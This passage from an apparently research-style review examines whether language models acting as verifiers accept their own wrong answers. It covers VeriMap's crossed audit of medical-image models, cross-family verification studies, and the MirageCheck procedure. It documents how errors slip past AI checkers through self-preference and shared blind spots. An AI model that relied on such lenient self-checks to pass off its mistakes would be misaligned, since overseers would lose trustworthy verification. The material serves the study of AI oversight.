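| The same wrong answer | *Correlated Errors*, Goel and colleagues' CAPA | Whether either model would notice the mistake when checking |
| The same wrong verdict | Kohli, Hossain and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Whether the verifiers share false acceptances or false rejections |

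The last row is the closest to the question of whether to replace a verifier, but combining the two kinds of wrong verdict can hide how often two verifiers accept the same wrong candidates. Peng and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as strict on coding records and the other two models as more permissive. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 10 wrong candidates and rejects 90 right ones, while a permissive verifier accepts 50 wrong candidates and rejects 10 right ones. If the 10 wrong candidates are among the 50 and the rejections don't overlap, the two share 10 of 150 errors, or 7%. Yet the permissive verifier accepts every wrong candidate that the strict one accepts, so adding it as a second check would catch nothing more. To measure how many more wrong candidates a second verifier would catch, one has to look at the wrong candidates alone.

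### Why shared mistakes hide the danger of self-checking

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an analysis of AI systems that write and test software, gives a formula for the share of tasks on which an error gets past the verifier. Let *b* be the chance that the generator makes an error on a given task, and *t* the chance that the verifier misses it. If nothing else links the two, then

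share that escapes = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the verifier tends to miss errors on the same tasks where the generator makes them. Suppose that half the tasks are hard. The generator makes errors on 40% of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, and the verifier misses 90% of errors on hard tasks and would miss 10% on easy ones. Multiplying the average error rate (20%) by the average miss rate (50%) suggests that errors go undetected on 10% of the tasks, but the actual figure is 18%. If every available model finds the same tasks hard, replacing the verifier keeps that figure at 18%.

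A crossed design would show no own-error effect in that case, because all verifiers would miss the generator's errors equally often. More generally, the effect shrinks as other models share more of a model's errors.

Suppose that model A accepts 90% of its own wrong answers. Model B also accepts 90% of the ones that rest on mistakes it shares with A, but only 20% of the rest. If 60 of A's 100 errors are shared, B accepts 62, which is 28 fewer than A does. If 90 are shared, B accepts 83, and the gap falls to 7. An experimenter who reported only the gap would find that the own-error effect had fallen by three quarters, although A still accepts 90% of its own errors.

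Ghanem instead proposes dividing the verifier's miss rate on the generator's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If A misses 90% of its own errors and 20% of independently planted ones, this ratio is 4.5, whether A shares 60 or 90 of its 100 errors with B. A developer can tell from the ratio that tests with planted errors are too optimistic, but not whether another model would help. Replacing A with B as the verifier would raise the number of errors caught from 10 to 38 if 60 are shared, but only to 17 if 90 are.

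## Whether models accept their own errors more often under controls

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin and colleagues report VeriMap, an audit with a fully crossed design. Six vision-language models, which take images as well as text, answered questions from five collections of medical images. Three of the models were general-purpose (Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Phi-4-Multimodal), and three were built for medicine (MedGemma-1.5-4B, Lingshu-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B).

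Each model first checked its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, and the published accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 81% of their right ones, so a model's approval was only weak evidence that an answer was right. In 68 cases, Phi-4 approved its answer of "yes" or "no" and then gave the opposite answer on a second attempt. It approved the second answer too in 63 of those cases.

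To separate a model's leniency toward wrong answers in general from any extra leniency toward its own, Jin and colleagues collected every wrong answer from all six models (20,394 answers to 4,646 questions) and had every model judge each one, for a total of 122,364 judgments. The models made each judgment in a new session, with the same prompt and no mention of which model had written the answer, so the assistant label can't explain the results.

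### What the odds ratios mean

Jin and colleagues analysed the judgments with a mixed-effects model, which extends the formula containing verifier, generator and own-error terms. The model has a separate own-error term for each of the six verifiers and a term for each dataset. It also includes random effects, which are small adjustments assumed to scatter around zero. There is one for each question, each answer, and each combination of question and verifier.

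The last of these helps with questions that a verifier can't judge. The verifier is likely to be lenient toward every wrong answer to such a question, and the adjustment should absorb that leniency. The data allow this comparison because the average question drew wrong answers from more than four of the six models. But each adjustment rests on only about four judgments, so the statistical model pulls it toward zero, and some of a verifier's trouble with a question may still be counted in the own-error term.

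The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 3 means that the odds of a verifier accepting a wrong answer are three times as high when it wrote the answer itself. The last two columns convert each ratio into acceptance rates for the verifier's own wrong answers, assuming it would accept the same answers 50% or 70% of the time if another model had written them.

| Verifier | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 50% becomes | 70% becomes |
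|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% | 88% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% | 93% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% | 95% |

All six ratios are well above 1, but the gap in overall acceptance rates is smaller than it might appear from the table, because verifiers are nearly certain to accept some answers whichever model wrote them. For such an answer, even MedGemma's ratio only raises a 99% chance of acceptance to 99.9%. In a smaller experiment with the same six models, verifiers accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

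An apparent own-error effect could still arise if a generator's errors were harder for some verifiers to detect than for others, but this would have to happen for all six models, and strongly for several.

### Right answers as a control

The smaller experiment tested for self-preference and compared right answers with wrong ones. Jin and colleagues drew 1,200 answers, half of them right and half wrong for every model on every dataset, and had all six models judge them. The table shows how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjustment for the verifier, generator and dataset. A ratio above 1 in the last column means the preference, measured in odds, was stronger on wrong answers.

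| Verifier | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of own right answers | Difference in points | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 36.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 3.52 |
| Lingshu | 18.7 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 1.66 |
| HuatuoGPT | 18.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.0 | 13.1 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| MedGemma | 13.0 | 14.0 | −1.0 | 0.82 |
| Phi-4 | 5.8 | 12.9 | −7.1 | 0.72 |

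On average, models preferred their own answers by 17.6 points when those answers were wrong and by 10.5 points when they were right. The difference is 7.09 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.0. Jin and colleagues conclude that general self-preference can't fully account for the own-error effect. That is a fair reading of the average, but the preference on right answers was more than half as large as the preference on wrong ones. Gemma-4 contributes most of the difference, which averages 3.3 points across the other five models.

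None of the six ratios in the last column was significant after correction for multiple tests, and four were below 1. Each verifier judged only 100 of its own wrong answers and 100 of its own right ones, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in a single model. MedGemma had by far the largest odds ratio in the main audit, but here it favored its own answers equally whether they were right or wrong.

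The two ways of measuring the difference can also give different results, as they do for HuatuoGPT. Suppose a verifier accepts 97% of its own right answers and 89% of other models' right answers, but 92% of its own wrong answers and 74% of other models' wrong answers. Its preference for its own answers is 8 percentage points when they are right and 18 when they are wrong, but in both cases the odds that it accepts an answer are about four times as high if it wrote the answer itself. A lenient verifier accepts nearly all right answers, so it has little room to favor its own. The extra points on wrong answers still matter to anyone who relies on the verifier, but they don't necessarily mean that it treats errors differently.

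### Giving the same wrong answer again

Jin and colleagues also had the models answer questions again without seeing the original answer. When the first answer was wrong, the second matched it or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. The stricter count behind the 76% figure covered 1,503 wrong answers. In that count, 8% of the second attempts were right and 16% were wrong in another way or unclear.

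A verifier that did nothing but answer again and compare would have done worse than the real ones. That procedure accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while ordinary verification accepted between 68% and 76%. The verifiers must therefore have rejected some errors that they would have repeated. They did not do it by looking much more closely at the image, to judge by a test in which Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one available. The models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70.4% of the right ones. (A similar image may show the same abnormality, so some of those verdicts may have remained reasonable.)

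These results fit a weaker form of the re-solving account, in which a verifier favors answers that match the one it would give. Its own answers nearly always match. Other models' right answers often do too, because two right answers to the same question are equivalent. Their wrong answers match less often, because there are many ways to be wrong.

The comparison with right answers can't rule out that verifiers accept their own errors more often only because they favor answers they would have given, whoever wrote them. Suppose a verifier is 21 percentage points more likely to accept such an answer, and that it would have given all of its own answers, half of other models' right answers and one in six of their wrong ones. It would then accept its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers, and its own wrong answers 17.5 points more often than other models' wrong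 answers. I chose these numbers to fit the experiment, and they reproduce both of its averages almost exactly without any preference for the verifier's own text.

It also overlaps with an older explanation of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assigned a high probability, whether or not they had written it. For an essay, this could be a matter of style, but Jin and colleagues asked for concise answers. When an answer is only a few words long, the wording a model assigns the highest probability is mostly just the answer it would give.

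### Choosing a wrong answer over a right one

Chen and colleagues gave models a task that should have been easier, because they could see the right answer. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and could declare a tie.

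In mathematics, the rate of harmful self-preference ranged from 30% for Llama 3.1 8B to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B. It ranged from 30% to 76% in general knowledge and from 40% to 68% in programming. More accurate models tended to have higher rates in mathematics and general knowledge. They made fewer errors, but favored their own wrong answers more often when the right answer was available.

The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over the seven opponents. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only 53% of the time against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A strong model rarely fails on problems that a much weaker one solves, so each of the 100% rates is probably based on only a few problems.

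A high rate also doesn't show that a model accepts its errors because it wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues repeated these experiments with another model's wrong answer in place of the judge's own. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave the replacements. But seven of the eleven judges gave their own wrong answers no higher probability than the replacements. In general knowledge, seven of the eleven gave their own wrong answers significantly higher probabilities, by 3 to 23 points.

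An appendix to the same study best tests the account based on matching answers. Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacements that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge, so mainly the reasoning and wording differed. Across the three subjects, eight of the eleven judges favored their own version no more than the replacement, and the average preference for their own version across all eleven was almost exactly zero. The other three judges, all among the largest models, did favor their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8.

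Most of these judges, then, seem to have been influenced more by what the wrong answer was than by who wrote it. The three exceptions may prefer their own way of arguing for a wrong answer, which would be hard to detect in a study of very short answers. However, the judges were choosing between two answers, and a model that prefers one version of an error might still accept both if asked about each separately.

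### The same wrong answer from different generators

The same comparison would work for verdicts on single answers. An experimenter would group the wrong answers to each question by meaning, then compare how often a verifier accepts its own wrong answer, the same wrong answer from another model, and a different wrong answer from another model. The table gives hypothetical acceptance rates for two extreme outcomes.

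| Wrong answer being judged | If only the content matters | If only the wording matters |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own | 85% | 85% |
| The same answer from another model | 85% | 65% |
| A different answer from another model | 65% | 65% |

All three kinds of answer should come from the same questions, since some questions might be harder for the verifier to judge. The experimenter would also need verifiers that had answered the question differently, since some errors are common because they are plausible, and a plausible error might fool any verifier. If models A and B both say that an abnormality is in the left lung and model C says that it is in the heart, the experimenter would test whether A accepts B's answer more readily than C does.

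VeriMap's data already contain much of what this requires. All wrong answers to a yes-or-no question have the same content, so a large own-error effect there would count against the explanation based on matching answers. When two generators wrote identical answers, the verifier received the same prompt for both because the generators' names were hidden, so authorship could not have affected the verdict. Jin and colleagues do not report either comparison. They leave the mechanism open, listing shared blind spots and answer style among the possibilities.

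The own-error effect would be good evidence for shared blind spots if it came entirely from the content of the answers. If it came from their wording instead, having another model paraphrase each answer before the check might be enough to remove it.

### Larger models and easier checks

The six models in VeriMap have at most about 8 billion parameters, and medical images seem to be unusually hard for such small models to check. In a preliminary comparison, five models accepted their wrong answers about medical images 22 to 34 percentage points more often than their wrong answers about general images. The prompt also required the verdict before the explanation, so a model had little chance to revise its verdict. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reasoning before the verdict cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful self-preference in mathematics from 57% to 19%.

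The own-error effect may disappear when the verifier has a source to check the answer against. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) had three models judge their own and one another's answers to questions about supplied documents, with false claims induced in some of the answers. Models caught the induced errors in their own answers 0.5 points less often than the other two models did, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points less often to 1.7 points more often. That difference is far smaller than the gaps in VeriMap. A verifier that has the document doesn't have to rely on the knowledge that produced the error, and an induced error need not reflect a blind spot.

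*Eval-Pair Matrix* also found that when a model's answer avoided the induced claim, that model flagged it less often than the other two models did. Some of these answers contained other errors, so the models may have been lenient toward their own uninduced mistakes, or they may have raised fewer false alarms.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested whether two large models could tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed imperfect tests. Each model judged its own programs and the other's. Both did poorly, scoring between 0.59 and 0.64 (0.5 is chance) regardless of which of the two had written the code. On a much smaller model's programs, they scored 0.89 and 0.79. The large models' errors therefore seem hard for any model to detect, although the study's main statistical test could not exclude an effect of authorship.

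Some evidence suggests that newer commercial models are lenient toward their own answers or those of their model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to children, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge whether responses were acceptable. Across 7,489 verdicts, it found that judges were modestly more lenient toward their own family. Like VeriMap, it adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, models' bias toward their own medical answers averaged 1.2 ranking positions. Neither result is limited to wrong answers, so both could reflect self-preference rather than a failure to see errors.

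### Five rounds of feedback

When Jin and colleagues ran their five-round feedback loop on 6,000 initial answers, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Of the runs that began with a wrong answer, 87.7% had a wrong answer approved at least once. In a separate test on two of the datasets, accuracy fell for five of the six models, including a 17.2-point drop for Qwen3-VL.

The instructions may have contributed to these losses. In the published prompt, the generator receives the verdict and must then "provide a corrected answer", even if the verdict was that the answer is correct. A model that follows this instruction literally will replace some right answers with wrong ones.

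The loop could produce this many false acceptances without any own-error effect. If the answers stayed wrong, a verifier that accepted wrong answers at random 71% of the time would accept at least once in five rounds 99.8% of the time. The observed figure is lower, presumably because a verifier that rejects an answer once tends to reject it again. The same model generated and verified the answers in every run, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors a different verifier would have missed.

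## Whether a verifier from another model family catches more

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of self-, intra-family and cross-family verification, testing 37 models on nine benchmarks. They found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers and the largest when models checked answers from other families. This fits the view that related models miss the same kinds of mistakes, though some of the difference would appear even if no model had special trouble with its own mistakes.

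### Deriving verifier gain

Lu and colleagues judge a verifier by how much it improves a generator that keeps answering until the verifier accepts. As before, *a* is the generator's accuracy, and *T* and *F* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The chance that it accepts any one attempt is then

*A* = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*F*.

The user receives the *n*th attempt if the verifier rejects the first *n* − 1 and accepts that one. The chance that this happens and that the answer is right is

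(1 − *A*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *aT*.

Adding up these chances for every *n* gives *aT*/*A*, which is the verifier's precision. Verifier gain is this precision minus *a*.

Suppose a generator is right half the time. If it checks itself and accepts 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.45/0.80, or 56%, a gain of 6 points. If an outside verifier accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, that share is 0.45/0.60, or 75%, a gain of 25 points. If the generator tries again whenever the outside verifier rejects an answer, and its last attempt counts when all are rejected, accuracy already reaches 71% with up to three attempts and 75% with up to ten.

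The calculation treats every problem as equally hard. Suppose the generator gets half the problems right every time and the other half wrong every time. The same acceptance rates give a verifier gain of 25 points, but asking again never corrects a wrong answer, so accuracy stays at 50%. When Lu and colleagues ran the procedure with 144 pairs of generators and verifiers, the predicted gains correlated with the actual ones, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. Verifier gain is therefore a reasonable way to rank pairs, but it can overstate the improvement for a generator that repeats its errors.

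### Gains by setting and by task

The main comparison used 21 chat models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged answers from all 21 and reasoned before giving its verdict. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, including the verifier's own, so the differences between settings can't be due to some answers being labeled as the assistant's.

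Models that were better at answering questions were also more accurate verifiers. But they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and those of other models in their family, and a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two strongest families, verifier gain was minimal when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from others in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families.

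The study counts its DeepSeek models as a different family from Qwen2.5, although they are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on answers from its R1 model. If related models tend to miss the same mistakes, this classification would make cross-family verification look worse than it is.

The gains also depended on the task. In all three settings, they were higher for school and competition mathematics, sudoku and satisfiability problems than for commonsense, general knowledge and science questions. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices was among the tasks with lower gains, even though it is pure arithmetic. This would be expected if verification helps most when the verifier doesn't have to solve the problem again, since checking a matrix product mostly means recomputing it.

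When a different model did the verifying, whether from the same family or another, gains were also larger on tasks that were easier for models. Gains from self-verification showed no such pattern and were small on all nine benchmarks. On factual questions, switching to another family may help little unless the new model knows more, because a verifier can correct a wrong date only if it has learned the right one.

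### How averaging can favor outside verifiers

A strong verifier judges only a strong generator in self-verification, but in cross-family verification it also judges many weak ones, whose errors are easier to catch and whose accuracy has more room to improve. Lu and colleagues average over all the generators in each setting, which doesn't remove this difference.

The strong and weak models from the earlier crossed-design example show how much this can matter. Their false acceptance rates contained no own-error effect. Suppose they belong to different families, the strong model answers 90% of questions correctly and the weak one 40%, and both accept 90% of right answers.

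| Verifier and generator | False acceptance rate | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model checks itself | 50% | 94.2% | 4.2 points |
| Weak model checks itself | 43% | 58.3% | 18.3 points |
| Strong model checks weak model | 20% | 75.0% | 35.0 points |
| Weak model checks strong model | 75% | 91.5% | 1.5 points |

Self-verification gains 11 points on average and cross-family verification gains 18, although neither model treats its own errors differently from the other's. Nearly all the benefit of using a verifier from another family comes from one pairing, in which a strong model corrects a weak one. The strong model would gain more from checking its own work than from having the weak model check it.

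The three trends in false acceptance that Lu and colleagues report could arise in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's remaining errors become harder to catch as it improves, so a better model has harder errors to catch when it judges itself, and also when it judges other models in its family if they are strong too. The generators from other families stay much the same whichever model does the judging, so a better verifier should accept fewer of their errors.

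None of this rules out a family effect. Jin and colleagues found a large own-error effect after adjusting for leniency and for the difficulty of each generator's errors, at least in small models that read medical images. Their statistical model could include a term for same-family pairs, and a grid of 21 verifiers and 21 generators would provide plenty of data to estimate it. Without such an estimate, we can't tell how much of the cross-family gain comes from different families missing different kinds of mistakes and how much comes from pairing strong verifiers with weak generators.

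### Verifiers that resemble the generator

Family is only a rough guide to how similarly two models solve problems, so Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the models' solutions were. They used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared different models' lists for the same problem. This part of the study covered 12 models, the three smallest from each family.

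Verifiers accepted more of a generator's wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's, both within and across model families. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. A developer choosing between two verifiers from other families might therefore prefer the one whose solutions are less similar to the generator's.

Generator difficulty could also produce this correlation. Accurate models often reach the same right answers and so write similar solutions, and their errors are hard to catch. Lu and colleagues handle this better with a second measure of similarity. For each pair, they calculated the probability the verifier assigned to the generator's text, then subtracted that generator's average across all verifiers. A generator whose errors are hard for every verifier to catch therefore no longer counts as more similar to all of them, so its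 difficulty should have little influence on the result.

The correlation with false acceptance remained, which is probably the study's best evidence that resemblance itself matters. Differences between verifiers could still explain it, since a model that assigns high probability to every model's text might also accept more wrong answers from every model. The correlation also doesn't show whether verifiers are accepting familiar mistakes or familiar wording.

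### Models that check their work while answering

Qwen3 and DeepSeek are reasoning models, and they often recheck their work before answering. Lu and colleagues searched every solution for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the two families that gained almost nothing from checking their answers again.

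The small gain may therefore reflect the selection problem described earlier, since a model that has already removed the mistakes it can find gains little from checking its answer again. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because it comes from four model families that differ in many other ways, and because a solution can contain "wait" without correcting anything.

The effects of reasoning post-training, which rewards models for solving problems correctly, are equally hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 chat models with their base models. Post-training raised average accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. It also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-verification, even though they rejected fewer right answers. But it substantially increased the gain from checking other families' answers,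 especially for Qwen3.

Post-training may well make a model more biased toward its own way of reasoning, as Lu and colleagues suggest. But in self-verification, post-training changes the generator as well as the verifier. The new model makes fewer errors, probably subtler ones, and has less room to improve. In cross-family verification, post-training improves the verifier while most of the generators stay the same. A cleaner test would have the base and chat models both judge the same two sets of answers, one from each model. The study includes such pairings, but it treats base and chat models as separate families and averages these pairings into the cross-family results.

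### Whether self-verification improves with scale

*Mind the Gap*, by Song and colleagues, seems to contradict these findings. It reported that self-verification becomes more useful with more pre-training, the initial stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, but Lu and colleagues found no greater self-improvement in more accurate models.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies measure improvement. In *Mind the Gap*, the relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the room left for it, grows with pre-training. The absolute gap, which is closer to verifier gain, showed no clear trend. Suppose filtering raises a small model's accuracy from 40% to 46% and a large model's from 80% to 84%. The large model's absolute gain is smaller, at 4 points instead of 6, but its relative gain is twice as large, because filtering removed a fifth of its errors and only a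 tenth of the small model's.

Lu and colleagues reply that the earlier study tested older model families, and that in their own experiments, too, older families gained more from self-verification. The age of the models probably matters, as does the earlier study's use of only base models, which had not had the post-training that teaches models to check their work as they answer.

Song and colleagues also had models verify one another's answers. The gap grew when the verifier was stronger and shrank when the generator was stronger. In self-verification, a larger model is both a stronger verifier and a stronger generator, so the two effects oppose each other, which helps explain why the absolute gap shows no trend. An outside verifier can be made stronger without changing the generator. This explains much of what Lu and colleagues found without appealing to model family, and it also means that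 a weak outside verifier may not help a strong generator.

### One review from each model, or two from the same one

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song tested whether a second review should come from a different model, using the 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 planted errors. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some reviewers saw only the finished work, while others also saw the original request. The table gives each reviewer's average F1 score for a single review.

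| Reviewer | Saw only the work | Also saw the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% | 24.0% |

No outside reviewer found a share of the errors significantly different from Claude's 28.6%. But one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The 95% interval for the difference is 7 to 22 percentage points.

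GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. In the run behind the headline result, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29. It is more relevant to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4 percentage points that was not significant (interval −2 to 10). A developer who could run two GPT-5.4 reviews might therefore gain little by replacing one of them with Claude.

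Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Together they found 85, 35 of which both models caught. But if each model had caught errors independently of the other, they would have found about 96 together, so they tended to miss the same errors.

Song worked alone, and the gaps in the records of Claude's reviews affect these results too. An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, and it could credit a comment just for pointing to the right line. It also compared comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the headline run were in English, so Claude may have received too little credit. GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files, and no record shows which folder it had access to. It may have been able to read the answer files, although none of its comments mentioned them.

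The planted errors also limit the conclusions. According to Song's logs, Claude planted them itself, in separate sessions, and recorded the correct versions. A model can't deliberately plant a mistake it doesn't know is one, so these errors can show whether Claude overlooks things it knows, but they can't include a false belief such as the one about 1900. An outside reviewer might therefore help more with Claude's real mistakes than it did here.

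The one check on real errors gives no sign that a verifier from another family catches more, though it used much older models. Song reanalyzed published verdicts on 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, of which 649 were wrong. In one version, the model that had written an answer reviewed it twice, with different prompts. In the other, Claude 3 Opus did one of the two reviews instead. The mixed pair caught 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Using Claude raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate for GPT-4's answers, and lowered both for Llama's. Claude thus seems to have changed how strict the review was more than how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

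### Choosing a verifier in practice

An outside verifier that is weaker than the generator can lower accuracy. A verifier that only filters answers does this if it accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, which can happen when the generator is right about things that the verifier has wrong. The risk is greater when the verifier may rewrite the answer. If it always substitutes its own solution, the system's accuracy drops to the verifier's own. Xiang and colleagues saw a milder drop in their coding experiment, where review by Codex lowered the pass rate of Claude's programs from 91.4% to 82.8%, while review by Claude raised the pass rate of Codex's programs from 71.6% to 89.7%.

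The safest way to choose a verifier is to test the available models on the generator's own answers, both right and wrong. The candidates should include the generator itself, in a new session, and a stronger model from the same family, which may beat a weaker model from another family. If a verifier accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers, its false acceptance rate is 50% with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so a small test will detect only large differences.

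Companies that sell AI review tools rarely publish comparisons between reviewers from the same model family and reviewers from another. GitHub's reviewing agent, Rubber Duck, uses a GPT model to review Claude's work and a Claude model to review GPT's (GitHub, 2026). In a test on difficult coding problems, GitHub found that adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The company attributes the improvement to the two families having different blind spots. But it reported no result for Sonnet with a Claude reviewer, so some or all of the improvement might have come from having any reviewer, regardless of family.

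OpenAI's figures have the opposite gap, since they cover a reviewer built on the same model as the generator but none built on a different model. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, the company's coding agent, had written entirely. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. The reviewer is evidently useful on code from its own model, but these figures don't measure how many bugs it missed, and an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. When Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer less time to reason, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code.

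A recent experiment with current models suggests that using a verifier from another family may do little to help catch subtle errors in finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models review one another's code and their own, with the author's name hidden. Each wrong program came with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were much stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs.

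A developer who replaced a Claude reviewer with a GPT reviewer would therefore see it catch many more errors, and might conclude that it lacked Claude's blind spots. But every reviewer's acceptance rate was at most about 15 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. If half the programs are correct and a reviewer accepts 95% of those and 80% of the rest, 54% of the programs it accepts are correct, up from 50% without review. The wrong programs were hard to catch because their authors had already checked them and submitted them as complete.

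## Whether a model can be made to catch its own errors

A model that believes 1900 was a leap year needs outside information to catch its mistake, for example from a calendar program or further training, so rewording the request to check won't help. If the model has the information but didn't use it, a different way of checking should be enough. Models already had the information they needed for most of the planted errors they corrected after the word "Wait", or after fine-tuning on examples of self-correction. Experiments that try to repair self-verification can help show how many of a model's real errors it also has the information to correct, although training is harder to interpret than prompting because it can also teach the model something new.

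### MirageCheck, step by step

Jin and colleagues designed a procedure called MirageCheck for the medical-image models in their audit. The same model does every step, each in a new session, without further training or an answer key. MirageCheck rechecks only answers that the model has already accepted, so it can withdraw an approval but can't reverse a rejection.

Suppose a model is asked which lung contains the mass on a chest X-ray. The mass is on the left of the image, and the model answers "the left lung". That is wrong, because a chest X-ray normally shows the patient from the front, with the left lung on the right of the image. The model accepts its answer anyway. MirageCheck then has it answer the question again without seeing the first answer, and this time it says "the right lung". MirageCheck has three more steps after this.

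1. In Contrast, the model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side of the image is the mass, and on which side is the letter L?" (The L marks the patient's left.)
2. In Measure, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the mass is on the left of the image and the L is on the right.
3. In Bind, the model sees this report and the two answers in random order, without the image or any sign of which answer came first. It picks the answer that the report supports, and the approval stands only if that is the original one.

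The second answer only determines what the model should look for. It doesn't count as evidence against the first, so the model can still accept a correct first answer when the second is wrong.

The example also shows two ways the procedure can fail. A model that had not learned what the L meant could describe the image perfectly and still pick "the left lung" in Bind. The procedure also has no disagreement to turn into a test if the model gives "the left lung" both times. These models usually did repeat their wrong answer when they tried a question again.

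### What MirageCheck gained and what it cost

Jin and colleagues first tried the idea in a simpler probe. When a model's second answer disagreed with an approved one, a new session measured the smallest visual difference between the two, and a fixed rule turned that observation into a verdict. The probe overturned 23.9% of wrong approvals (2,809) and 12.1% of correct ones (1,064). It was selective but far from precise, since 73% of the approvals it overturned had been wrong, compared with about 57% of all approvals.

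The table compares the full procedure with ordinary self-verification and with self-grounded verification (SGV), in which the model writes its findings before it sees the proposed answer. SGV was the strongest baseline that initially hides the answer. The figures are averages over the six models and five datasets, and the last column is calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
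|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-verification | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| SGV | 59.4% | 73.9% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 64.5% |

MirageCheck accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than SGV did, but also about 9.5 points fewer of the right ones. (Another table in the paper implies a larger fall in false acceptance, of 19.4 points.) On one dataset, PMC-VQA, false acceptance fell from 72.5% under ordinary self-verification to 40.3%, while false rejection rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. For a generator that is right 41% of the time, the averages in the table would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 44% to 50%, a verifier gain of 9 points instead of 3.

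MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, but the extra calls don't explain its advantage. A majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck on the same cases. But the vote rejected fewer right answers, 11% compared with MirageCheck's 25%.

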